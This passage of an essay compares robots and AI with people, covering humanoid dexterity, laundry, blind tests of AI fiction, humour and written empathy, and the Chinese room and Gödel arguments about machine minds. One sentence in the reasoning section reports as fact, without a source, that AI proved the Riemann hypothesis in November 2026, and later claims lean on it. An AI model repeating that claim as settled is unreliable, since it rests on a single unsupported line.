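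Brooks was criticising a plan Figure AI and Tesla had announced to teach humanoid robots manual skills mainly from videos of people using their hands. The companies hope that a program trained on enough of these videos will learn to control a robot's hands, much as language models learned to write from text.

He answered that the famous successes of machine learning all depended on people preparing the data well. Speech recognition starts by splitting sound into bands of frequencies, using methods that engineers first developed for telephones. Image recognition uses a network design that copies part of the visual system of cats and monkeys. Language models break text into words and parts of words. People could prepare the data in these ways because they had long been able to record sound, pictures and language and transmit them over long distances. No such technology exists for touch, so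 nobody can record what a potter's fingers feel and play it back to an apprentice.

Human dexterity depends heavily on touch. Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of a hand, with roughly 1,000 at each fingertip. He also describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she drops and fumbles matches and takes about four times as long. Even a video that captured all her hand movements before the anaesthetic would not record the touch sensations she relied on to make them.

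Brooks concluded that humanoids were more than ten years away from profitably doing even minimally dexterous work, and said that training on video alone was probably "an expensive mistake". He has a stake in the answer, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why he doesn't build humanoids. He has also spent decades trying to make robot hands work.

The argument is strong against training on video alone, but weaker as evidence that dexterity is far off. The woman lit the match with numb fingertips, although she could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles. A robot that took 28 seconds would be slow, but it could still be useful, particularly if it worked all night. Other sensors may also substitute for human touch. Burden and colleagues note that engineered strain sensors can detect much smaller changes than biological ones, and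 a gripper can have a camera in its palm.

Touch data does not have to remain scarce either. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that attaches a robot hand to a glove, about ten centimetres from the wearer's hand. The robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements, and sensors in its fingers and palm record what it touches. This captures only part of what the wearer feels, but it shows that researchers can collect such data when they set out to.

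The three past successes Brooks cites are also a weak basis for a rule about what learning requires. By his own account, language models did far better than anyone expected without any experience of the world beyond text. The Meta researcher Yann LeCun argued instead that robots need more visual data, because a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had in training. That comparison is a little misleading. Blind children learn to dress themselves, so the amount a child has seen can't be what matters most.

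### Doing the laundry

Laundry is a good test because nearly every adult can do it and a robot that could do it would be worth buying. *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (Robohub, October 2026), by Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University, reports that no robot system can yet reliably do the whole job, from carrying the basket and sorting the clothes to hanging, folding and ironing them. Robots can fold some things, but they still have trouble with clothes of different shapes, materials and degrees of creasing.

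Robots that fold clothes usually run a general control model. This neural network turns camera images, and often a spoken or written instruction, directly into joint commands. Older robots handled seeing, planning and moving in separate programs. Cheng Hao of Booster Robotics, whose robots play football at the Games, told Sun and colleagues that those stages had been disconnected from one another. A single network avoids this separation by handling all three stages together.

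Developers commonly train such a model by demonstration. In Holson's description, quoted by Brooks, a person steers the robot through a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times, and the network learns to imitate the recordings. The person usually can't feel what the robot touches and can do little more with its fingers than open and close them. Judging from videos, Holson guessed that this gives a precision of one to three centimetres. That is enough to fold a towel, which a robot can do by pinching the corners and checking the result with a camera, but probably too coarse to fasten a shirt button, which is only about one centimetre wide.

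Holson therefore proposed an alternative Olympics of 15 chores that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a dress shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out and fastening at least one button, or cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. These were 2025 challenges, and robots may manage some of them soon, but Brooks thought it would be easy to come up with another 15 or 30.

The 2026 Games moved partly in this direction, with 21 events based on practical work in nine settings. In the home event, robots had to put things away, handle clothes, respond to new instructions and then return to the task they had interrupted. Some of these tests lasted 20 to 30 minutes, far longer than one of Holson's demonstrations. Robots from the Chinese company Galbot won the home, restaurant and retail events.

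Galbot's gold medal means its robots did better than other robots. To compare them with people, we would need to know how often they succeeded in homes and with objects they had never encountered, how long they took, and how often somebody had to step in. Fung suggests similar questions, and thinks we would learn more from the answers than from a viral video.

Robots probably do poorly at unfamiliar work. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, told Xinhua that robots need retraining for each new assignment, and he called this limited ability to generalise the industry's biggest bottleneck. Wang sells humanoids, so he had a commercial reason to play down the problem.

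A robot's success rate matters less if it can recover from its mistakes. Suppose a robot folds each garment correctly 95% of the time. It has a 36% chance of getting through a load of 20 without an error (0.95^20), and on average somebody has to help once per load. If the robot notices each failure and tries again with the same odds, it fails on one garment in 400, and its chance of finishing the load alone rises to 95%. In practice the second attempt may fail for the same reason as the first, such as a sleeve caught inside another shirt, so the gain would be smaller. Even so, the ability to notice mistakes could help more than a large improvement in folding.

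Fung also explains why one robot's skill is hard to transfer to a robot with a different body. A fixed arm with an overhead camera can reach across a table without risk of falling, while a humanoid has to shift its hips and feet to do the same. Copying a program to an identical robot avoids the problem. The Open X-Embodiment project has pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot to find what carries over between different bodies. A robot can learn from another where a shirt's shoulders are likely to be, but it still has to work out how to reach them with its own body.

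### Reasoning

A robot can run a reasoning model on its own computer or consult one over a network, so what software can do also counts as a robot's ability on tasks that require no physical action. In November 2026, for example, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859.

The best specialists, working without AI, had failed for more than 150 years. Machines are at least as good as the best people at this kind of work.

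Little of language models' ability carries over to physical tasks. Scientific American compares the models to people who have read every book about sailing but never left dry land. The comparison fits physical skills such as steering, though reading does give a beginner some advantages. A robot with a language model can work out that wool needs a cool wash and that a red sock should stay out of the white load, but it may be unable to take the sock out.

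### The abilities side by side

Each mark below is relative to the people named in it and applies only under the conditions in its row. Different machines earned the marks, although Tiangong Ultra's technical director told Sun and colleagues that the same model both sprinted and jumped, with slight changes to its waist. "Matched" on a production line means that employers have long used robots in place of workers for the task, and in conversation it means that models can pass for human.

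| Ability | Compared with | Robots in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Running 100 m to a half marathon on a prepared course | Fastest runners | Exceeded |
| High jump, from a standing start | Best high jumpers | Exceeded |
| Calculation and chess | Best specialists | Exceeded |
| Proving hard theorems | Best mathematicians | At least matched |
| Short typed conversation with a stranger | Average person | Matched |
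| Moving known parts on a production line | Factory worker | Matched |
| Handing over a baton at speed | Relay sprinters | Behind |
| Running over rough or unfamiliar ground | Average adult | Behind |
| Walking safely through a crowd | Average adult | Behind |
| Handling small objects by touch | Average adult | Behind |
| Folding clothes of every kind | Average adult | Behind |
| Doing the whole laundry | Average adult | Behind |
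| Starting a new manual task without retraining | Average adult | Behind |

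## Abilities said to escape measurement

Robots have clearly beaten people only at abilities that have an agreed measure, such as sprinting and chess. Critics of the singularity often reply that the most important abilities have no such measure. In *AI and the Singularity*, a collection of essays they edited, Logan and Braga (2020) list many traits they consider unique to humans, including curiosity, imagination, intuition, joy, morality, wisdom "and even humor".

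People who say that such a trait cannot be quantified may mean only that nobody has measured it yet. People could tell hot water from cold long before anyone built a thermometer. Similarly, they can now recognize robustness in a running robot but do not yet have a way to measure it.

People who say an ability cannot be measured may instead mean that it can only be measured by asking people. For example, no instrument can detect whether a joke is good, so a researcher would have to ask an audience, and most audiences can tell.

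A trait can also be real but private. How much a tooth hurts, for example, is a fact about the patient that a dentist has to infer from what the patient says and does.

The worth of the trait may instead depend on who or what has it. Parents who keep their daughter's drawing on the fridge would not swap it for a better one by the neighbours' child. No measurement of the drawing would explain this, since they value it because she drew it.

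The table sorts the usual list by these four meanings. An empty cell means that the trait has little to do with that meaning.

| Trait | Not yet measured | Needs judges | Private | Depends on who has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | | Whether a poem is original and good | | Whether the poem comes out of somebody's life |
| Humour | | Whether a joke is funny | Being amused | |
| Empathy | Reading a mood correctly | Whether a reply is kind | Feeling with someone | Comfort from a person with the same loss |
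| Love | Care over many years | Whether someone behaves lovingly | The feeling itself | Love from one's own mother |
| Intuition | How often hunches are right | | The sense of just knowing | |
| Wisdom | How advice turns out | Whether advice is sound | | Advice from someone who has lived through it |
| Taste | | Whether someone chooses well | Enjoyment | |
| Consciousness | | | Felt experience | |
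| Soul | | Whether a performance has "soul" | An inner self that nobody else can observe | A gift that God gave to humans |

Most of these traits belong in several columns, so two people can argue about whether a robot has empathy and mean different things by it. If one objects that the robot will write clumsy letters of condolence and the other that it will feel nothing as it writes them, good letters would answer only the first objection.

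Even "soul" has an everyday sense that people can judge. *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) quotes a reader who praised a human translation for "having soul". Other readers of the same pages can agree or disagree, but they could not detect by reading the soul that many religions ascribe to people.

### Traits nobody has measured yet

Intuition can be measured by checking how often people's hunches are right. It sounds hard to measure because people often cannot say where a hunch came from, but the check doesn't depend on their knowing. For example, an experienced nurse could look at each of 100 patients for a minute and name the ones she thinks will get worse overnight. Comparing her list with the patients' conditions the next morning would show how accurate she was.

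Researchers would have to count separately how many of the patients who got worse she had named and how many of the others she had named by mistake. If they counted only correct answers, and ten of 100 patients got worse, someone who named nobody would be right about 90 without having noticed anything. A robot could take the same test on the same ward.

Wisdom is harder to test, because advice can take years to turn out well or badly, and luck plays a large part. Researchers could randomly assign 1,000 people to a human or robot adviser and compare their lives ten years later, which would average out most of the luck. They would still have to decide whether to compare incomes, friendships or contentment. An adviser's clients might do well on one measure and badly on another, and more precise measurement would not settle which matters.

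When a trait is hard to measure, researchers often measure something easier and hope that the two are correlated. The most widely used creativity tests measure divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas, such as unusual uses for a brick. Baer and McKool (2014), in *The Gold Standard for Assessing Creativity*, write that these tests have little validity, meaning that they do not really measure creativity. A language model can list many uses for a brick, but that would not show that it can write a good story.

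Automatic measures of text have the same weakness. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) tested seven of them on short stories that people had also rated. One of the seven, the Creativity Index, was designed to measure creativity, but its correlation with readers' ratings of creativity was only 0.07, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that both rank the stories in the same order. Readers also tended to give slightly lower ratings to stories with less predictable wording, so a program that treated unpredictability as a sign of creativity would tend to favor stories that readers rated lower.

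These failures do not show that creativity is beyond measurement. Tutone and colleagues knew the index had failed only because they could compare it with a better measure, readers' opinions of the stories.

### How judgement becomes measurement

In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced a method of measuring creativity based on people's opinions. She defined a product as creative to the extent that appropriate observers, meaning people who know the field, independently agree that it is. For a poem, these could be poets. Jeffries (2012), in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique*, explains that this removes the need for explicit criteria, because judges can agree that a poem is creative without knowing why. Each judge rates the poems alone, and researchers then average the ratings.

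Averaging helps because the judges' individual quirks partly cancel out. Suppose any two judges' ratings correlate at 0.3, which is fairly weak. The average of ten judges' ratings then has a reliability of (10 × 0.3) / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 0.81, so if a second panel of ten similar judges rated the same poems, the two panels' averages would correlate at about 0.81.

If any two judges' scores have a correlation of only 0.1, the average score of ten judges has a reliability of 0.53, and the average of 100 has a reliability of 0.92. A large enough panel therefore produces a stable average even if its members hardly agree. But averaging does not remove a bias that the judges share. If they all like long poems, a panel of 1,000 will consistently favour long poems.

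Many researchers consider Amabile's method the gold standard, but *A scattered CAT*, a critical review by Cseh and Jeffries, notes that the method's reliability depends on specific procedural choices.

Judges often find it easier to say which of two poems is better than to give each a mark out of five. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns such choices into a scale. It gives each poem a score and assumes that the chance of a judge preferring poem A to poem B depends only on the gap between their scores:

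probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−gap), where gap = score of A − score of B

Solving for the gap gives the natural logarithm of the odds. If judges prefer A to B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. If they also prefer B to a third poem, C, 75% of the time, A should be 2.20 above C. The formula then predicts that judges will prefer A to C by 9 to 1, or 90% of the time.

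Chess federations rate players in much the same way, but the rules of chess determine who wins, while a poem wins if a judge likes it better. The scale therefore measures certain judges' preferences among certain poems, which may or may not reflect creativity. The scale also has no natural zero, so it cannot show that one poem is twice as creative as another.

The formula fits almost any result for two poems but can fail with three. Suppose one judge ranks the poems A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Each judge is consistent, but as a group they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The formula gives all three poems the same score and predicts a 50% split for every pair.

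The formula also gives the same gap of 1.10 whether every judge chooses A three times in four or three-quarters of the judges always choose A and the rest never do. In the second case, the judges don't share a scale, and the gap doesn't describe any individual judge's taste.

Biased judges are a more common problem, particularly now that many researchers save time by using language models as judges. Tutone and colleagues had a language model rate 100 stories by people and 100 by AI, without telling it which were which. It gave every AI story full marks for creativity and rated the AI stories significantly higher on all eleven qualities. For surprise, its ratings of the human stories had almost no correlation (0.01) with readers' ratings. A test that relies on such a judge mostly measures how well the writing matches what language models rate highly.

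### Fiction and poetry

In a blind test by Tutone and colleagues, readers rated 200 stories without knowing which were written by humans and which by AI. The human stories averaged 3.16 out of 5 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be chance. Readers also rated the AI stories as more elaborate (3.54 against 3.17) and more authentic (3.50 against 3.27), though neither difference is quite statistically significant after a strict correction for comparing eleven qualities at once. The human stories came from WritingPrompts, a collection that internet users wrote for fun, so the test compared AI with amateur writers.

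*Bot or not*, by Sydney Sears and Deena Weisberg of Villanova University, had far more readers. In the preprint, 1,498 adults each read one story, by a human or by ChatGPT, and gave the ChatGPT stories higher ratings for being good and absorbing. This part was not fully blind, because the researchers told half the readers that a human had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had. Another 905 adults read both kinds of story and did no better than chance at guessing which was which. Self-described experts on fiction were no better at guessing, but self-described experts on AI were. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) mentions six stories in the published study, which are too few to support firm conclusions about fiction in general, however many people rate them.

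*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) provides the most informative comparison with trained writers. In the study, 28 writers trained at leading American creative-writing programmes wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of famous authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Three language models got the same instructions. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of excerpts blind, with no writer judging their own work.

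When the models worked from instructions alone, the experts preferred the machine's excerpt for writing quality only about one time in four. General readers chose it 50–62% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one at a time. After that, the experts preferred the machine's writing 58% of the time and general readers 70%. The median cost of training the model and generating the text was $81 per author.

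Experts chose the machine's excerpt 58% of the time after this training, which is odds of 1.38 to 1. The paper reports this preference as an odds ratio of 1.87, which could be mistaken for odds of nearly two to one. The ratio is higher because it divides the odds of choosing the machine's excerpt by the odds of choosing the human's, which squares the odds when there are only two excerpts to choose from. On the Bradley-Terry scale the gap is 0.32, compared with 0.85 for general readers, so the experts' preference was fairly slight.

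The experts also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, agreement about writing quality before the extra training was 0.41 among the experts and 0.08 among the general readers. With 516 general readers, the average is still stable, but it doesn't show how much their tastes differed.

Even the experts' verdict doesn't put the machine ahead of the best specialists, because it outdid people imitating Han Kang, not Han Kang herself. Successful novelists did take part in an informal test on the blog of the fantasy writer Mark Lawrence (2025). The human contributors, including Lawrence and Robin Hobb, have together sold about 15 million books. Readers rated eight stories of about 350 words each and guessed who had written them. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*,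 they could not reliably tell the AI stories from the human ones and preferred the AI stories. However, successful fantasy novelists are not necessarily specialists in such short fiction.

An early study of poetry, Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), compared poems by famous poets with poems by GPT-3.5, now a very old model. Participants were more likely to think a human had written the machine's poems than the poets' poems. In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Nature Asia reports that those who didn't know who or what had written the poems preferred the machine's.

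Porter and Machery suggested that the machine's poems were simpler, and that non-experts mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, also thought that easy poems please non-experts, but did not think that pleasing them made the poetry good. They largely agree about why people liked the machine's poems but disagree about how much that matters.

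Other studies have had similar results. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists two comparisons in which average readers preferred AI writing and two in which literary experts preferred professional writers. But ordinary readers do not always prefer AI writing. Appel, Malecki and colleagues gave 380 people a story by either ChatGPT or a student, without telling them which. Readers found the two kinds of story equally novel and entertaining, but were less absorbed in the world of ChatGPT's stories. The researchers attributed this to ChatGPT's use of fewer personal pronouns, which seems easy to correct.

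Pleasing the public and satisfying experts are better treated as separate abilities. Machines have at least matched people at pleasing the public with short texts. They can also satisfy experts, but in Chakrabarty and colleagues' test they needed extra training on one author's books to do so. A robot that surpassed human writers in every respect would have to do both, at any length and in a style of its own.

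### Humour

Judges agree poorly about humour, though it should be the easiest of these traits to judge because people either laugh or don't. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people compared 60 pairs of jokes about news headlines without knowing where the jokes came from, and all three agreed on 31.7% of the pairs. They would have agreed on 25% if each had tossed a coin, so a scale built on their choices would reflect three different senses of humour.

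*HumorRank* (2026) used the Bradley-Terry formula to rank nine language models by how funny they are. Two other language models acted as judges, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.889, which means they put 34 of the 36 pairs of models in the same order. The judges could agree this closely because they share the same bias. The ranking also does not show whether any of the models is funnier than a person.

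*Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) compared language models with people at Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players improvise funny answers to a prompt. The models' answers fell between those of weak and average human players. The models did worse as judges, because they overrated answers unrelated to the prompt, and their funniness ratings correlated with people's at only 0.17 to 0.27. People's funniness ratings were most closely related to their ratings of empathy, while the models' were most closely related to novelty, which may explain why they overrated irrelevant answers.

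Judged humour is therefore one of the few abilities on the list where people still seem to be ahead, though the evidence is thin, covers only written jokes, and comes from models more than a year old. Pauses, facial expressions and reactions to hecklers are a large part of a comedian's act, and a transcript omits most of them.

### Written empathy

AI has done better in blind tests of written empathy than in most tests of fiction. Many people nevertheless consider empathy uniquely human, including 26 of the 36 patients and supporters interviewed for *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems*.

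Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four experiments with 556 participants in total. They wrote ten short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences and collected replies from GPT-4 and from people. In the first experiment, the human replies came from the five most compassionate of ten writers recruited online. Raters who did not know the source rated GPT-4's replies 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and the human replies 3.50.

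The third experiment compared GPT-4's replies with those of trained volunteers from crisis lines in Toronto. Blind raters preferred GPT-4's reply 74% of the time. Raters who knew which replies came from a machine also preferred GPT-4's, but less strongly. GPT-4's lead in compassion was larger for accounts of bad experiences than for good ones. Raters in the last experiment also found its replies more understanding, validating and caring than the volunteers'.

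These results are clear, but each comparison used replies from only five human writers, and adding more raters would not make those five more representative. The crisis volunteers were also doing an unfamiliar job. They normally listen and talk to callers, but here they wrote a single message to a stranger who could not answer.

Raters also found the volunteers no more compassionate than the five chosen amateurs, which raises doubts about the test. Training may add little to a short written reply, or it may add something the test cannot detect, such as knowing when to stop talking. The amateurs had an advantage, because the researchers had selected the best of them but not the best of the volunteers.

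The raters were onlookers, and a person in distress might prefer a different reply. But Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who received the replies themselves also tended to rate the AI's as more supportive. That makes it less likely that AI replies impress only onlookers, but it leaves open whether the recipients were any better off a week later.

### The surface of a trait

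A common objection to all these tests is that they reward superficial signs of a trait, and there is some evidence for this. Tutone and colleagues found that readers tended to consider a story more elaborate if its sentences repeated the same grammatical patterns. *The Reader is the Metric* describes a group of mostly lay readers who valued varied vocabulary and easy reading, both of which a machine can supply without having anything to say.

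Developers have also trained chatbots to give answers that people like. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-4 partly on people's ratings of its answers. High ratings may still reflect real ability, but they are weaker evidence of it than they would be for someone without such training.

The other half of the objection concerns length. The writer Ben Mauk, in *a simple question about ai and art*, asks why nearly all attempts to show that AI can write literature use short excerpts and models that imitate particular authors. Chakrabarty and colleagues defended their 450-word excerpts by arguing that an excerpt isolates the voice and style that a writer must sustain in a longer work, and that people also build novels out of smaller pieces. That is a fair defence of a test of style, but not of plot, because 450 words is too short to set up a clue and return to it many chapters later. Lawrence expected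 readers to prefer human-written 20,000-word novellas to AI ones every time, but he could not get enough people to write or read them.

Ferstler and colleagues tested longer exposure, but they used translations, so the AI did not have to invent a plot. Fifteen keen readers each read about the first 8,000 words of two novels, in both a published human translation and an AI translation. They preferred to continue with the human version in 19 of 30 cases, too few to rule out chance, and correctly identified the AI version in 17 of 30 guesses. A day or more later, they compared the same texts in passages of about 300 words and preferred the human version in 522 of 772 cases, or 68%.

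The AI did slightly worse with the passages than with the long excerpts, the opposite of what we would expect if short samples favored machines. Reading two versions side by side may expose clumsy phrases that a reader absorbed in the story would overlook. But the AI's quality varied more within a book than the human translators' did, and this unevenness could matter a lot in a complete novel.

Sales are a rough test of how well machines write whole books. Holloway's *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings* mentions a study of more than 14,000 self-published titles in which those with signs of AI generation sold less than human-written ones. This fits the view that machines do worse at full length, but people who generate books quickly may also spend less on editing, covers and advertising.

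Defenders of blind tests reply that people judge one another in the same way. Poetry prize juries read the poems and cannot inspect the poets' minds, and patients may decide within a minute whether a doctor cares about them. If a short sample is enough to credit a person with creativity or empathy, it seems unfair to reject the same sample from a machine.

The reply is right about the work being judged. If readers prefer the machine's letter of condolence, it is the better letter by their standards, and calling its qualities superficial does not make the human's letter any better. But people usually also infer from a letter how its writer will behave. Someone who writes thoughtfully after a funeral will probably also bring food, listen, and remember the date a year later, because these abilities tend to go together in people. A machine may have one without the others, just as a robot that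 can sprint may be unable to stop, so researchers have to test each one separately.

### With a robot in the room

All the comparisons above used written replies, which cannot include facial expressions or a hand on the shoulder, so they do not cover much of what people mean by comforting someone. Participants in the kidney transplant interviews used "human touch" to mean a mixture of empathy, emotional understanding, nonverbal cues and sensitivity to the situation.

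Blind tests are hard to design for abilities that require physical presence. If researchers sent a robot to some patients and a nurse to others to compare how comforting they were, the patients would see at once which visitor they had, and this will remain true until robots can pass for human at close range.

Researchers can hide whether a person or a machine is in control by giving both the same robot body. Hriscu and colleagues did this by having either a language model or a hidden person run the same robot. A similar experiment could test whether the model or the person chooses more comforting words, or better judges when to stay silent. It could not show how well a robot comforts people compared with a nurse in the room, because the nurse would have to work through the robot's voice and arms.

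Researchers could instead give up on blinding and record effects that depend less on opinions, such as how soon after a visit a patient falls asleep or how much pain relief they ask for. Expectations can affect these too, but not everyone has expectations about robots. Babies don't, so researchers could time how long a crying baby takes to settle in a robot's arms and in a stranger's.

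## Consciousness and understanding

Felt experience is probably the trait people most often say robots cannot have. Philosophers call it phenomenal consciousness, meaning what it is like to be in a given state, such as smelling coffee or feeling cold. The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the usual definition in 1974, that an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism. There is probably something it is like to be a bat, but not a stone. A robot that felt nothing might still settle a baby as quickly as a stranger could.

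Consciousness is different from intelligence. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) takes intelligence to be about what a system can do and consciousness to be mainly about what it is like to be that system. A chess program can play very well without feeling anything, and a newborn baby can feel hungry without being able to do much about it.

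Self-monitoring does not make a robot conscious. A robot that slows down when its knee motor gets too hot is monitoring itself, but so is a kettle that switches itself off. Reports of feelings do not settle whether a robot is conscious either, since a one-line program can print "my knee hurts" and a completely paralysed patient may be in pain but unable to report it. Language models have learned from a vast number of sentences in which people describe their feelings, so they could produce similar sentences whether or not they felt anything.

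People are easily swayed by such sentences. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth (2026) observes that nobody, as far as he knows, has called AlphaFold conscious. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and its inner workings are rather similar to those of a language model, but it doesn't produce sentences.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued that a computer could converse perfectly without understanding a word. He imagined himself locked in a room with a set of rules in English for matching Chinese characters by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese about a story. Searle, who knows no Chinese, follows the rules and passes out characters that, unknown to him, answer the questions. The rules are so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A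 computer running the same rules as a program would have nothing that he lacks, so he concluded that it would not understand Chinese either.

One common reply is that Searle is only part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rules and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and that he would then be the whole system but still wouldn't understand Chinese.

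This answer relies heavily on intuition about a situation nobody could experience. A language model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) typically needs about 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce each token. A person doing one operation a second without sleeping would need more than 6,000 years per token. It is hard to trust anyone's intuition about what such a system would understand if it ran trillions of times faster. Searle's ignorance of Chinese may also be irrelevant, because nobody expects a single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain to understand Chinese.

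According to the robot reply, a computer confined to text might not understand anything, but a robot could, because its camera and arms let it connect the word "hamburger" with actual hamburgers. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms and legs, but he doesn't know this. He is still only matching symbols by their shapes, so in his view the robot understands nothing.

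The camera does add something, because the robot's symbols now vary with what is in front of it. Searle's answer works only if the person inside has to know where the symbols come from. People see and hear even though nothing in a single neuron identifies whether its signals started in an eye or an ear.

Searle denied only that running a program is enough for a machine to think. He called it obvious that machines can think, because he considered people to be machines. He thought an artificial machine could think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain, perhaps even with a different chemistry. He also granted that if a robot behaved just like a human, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with a mind, until we learned that a program explained its behaviour.

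### A lasting gap?

J. Mark Bishop, a professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths in London, was once Kevin Warwick's colleague at Reading and never accepted his forecast. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, Bishop predicts a permanent "humanity gap". He argues that however good AI becomes, a human mind working with an AI will be more powerful than the same AI alone. He bases this on the Chinese room argument, his own Dancing with Pixies argument, and Gödel's theorem.

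Dancing with Pixies starts by supposing that a robot feels pain because its program passes through a certain series of states, say A, B, B, C. A rock also passes through a series of physical states over the same few seconds, as it warms in the sun. Anyone can label the rock's first state A, its second and third B, and its fourth C. Under these labels, the rock has passed through the same series as the robot. If the series is enough for pain, the rock was in pain too, and so was everything else in the universe. Bishop thinks we should reject this conclusion, and with it the idea that running a program can produce feeling.

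The usual objection is that the labels describe only what happened. If somebody had touched the robot's other hand, its program would have gone into a different state, and no label on the rock corresponds to that state. Bishop could reply that events that never happened cannot affect what a robot feels now. This reply is reasonable, but philosophers still dispute it.

Even if Bishop is right about pixies and the Chinese room, neither argument establishes the gap he predicts, because neither identifies a task that a machine would fail. A person's consciousness does not improve an AI's results unless it helps them contribute something useful. For example, someone who overrules a much stronger chess program will usually make the position worse. Of Bishop's three arguments, only the one from Gödel's theorem concerns something a machine could not do.

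### Gödel's theorem

A formal system consists of starting assumptions and fixed rules for deriving further statements from them. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that covers simple arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. He showed how to construct a sentence, usually called G, that in effect means "this sentence cannot be proved in this system". If the system could prove G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, which makes G true.

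The Oxford philosopher John Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, applied Gödel's incompleteness theorem to minds. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic by fixed rules corresponds to a formal system, so there is a statement, G, that it cannot produce. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. Engineers could add G to the machine's assumptions, but that would create a new machine with a new G. Lucas concluded that no machine can do everything a mind can.

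Turing had already objected that such a victory would be petty, since it would be over one machine at a time. Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which are superior, and he admitted that the question the machine cannot answer is "rather niggling". Even a niggling exception would refute the claim that a single robot will surpass humans in every respect, but not the claim that a fleet of robots will, because a second robot could prove the sentence that the first could not.

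The standard reply is that Lucas assumes too much about people. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and a suitable machine can prove that too. To assert G outright, a person has to know that the system is consistent. If the system is supposed to be a complete model of the person's own mind, this means knowing that their own reasoning is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that no consistent formal system of this kind can prove its own consistency. So if people are machines, they may be unable to prove their own consistency, and Lucas cannot assume that they can without assuming his conclusion.

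People may also be inconsistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* gives Lucas's answer that human inconsistencies are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a mind that accepted contradictions might believe anything. But mistakes can go unnoticed for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody exposed its flaw until 1890. A robot can also make mistakes and correct them. Its assertions then need not form a consistent system, so Gödel's theorem does not limit what it may assert.

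Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that a system complex enough to model a human mind might be too complicated for anyone to find its Gödel sentence, G. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help. C. H. Whiteley had already applied the same kind of argument to Lucas in 1962, with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, and if he doesn't, it is true and he has missed a truth that other people can see. Being unable to assert such a truth consistently therefore does not distinguish machines from people.

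The physicist Roger Penrose offered a new version in 1994. He supposed that a formal system F captures all of his reasoning, then added to F the assumption that he is F. He claimed to know that his reasoning is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, so he could see that the enlarged system is sound and its G is true. But the enlarged system cannot prove its own G, even though it is supposed to capture everything he can see. Penrose concluded that no such F exists. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers considered the claim to know one's own soundness the weakest step and argued that this claim alone leads to a contradiction.

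Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in 1951, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that nobody can ever solve. His theorems do not settle which. AI has proved theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, so any limit Gödel's theorems set seems to lie far from the problems mathematicians work on.

### Consciousness and living bodies

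Seth makes a more biological case against computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness. A computer's designers separate software from hardware so that the same program gives the same results on different machines. Brains evolved without any need for this separation, and Seth doubts that anyone could separate what a brain does from what it is made of. Some neurons, for example, seem to fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their metabolism. Others use nitric oxide, a gas that spreads freely through cell membranes instead of passing along fixed connections.

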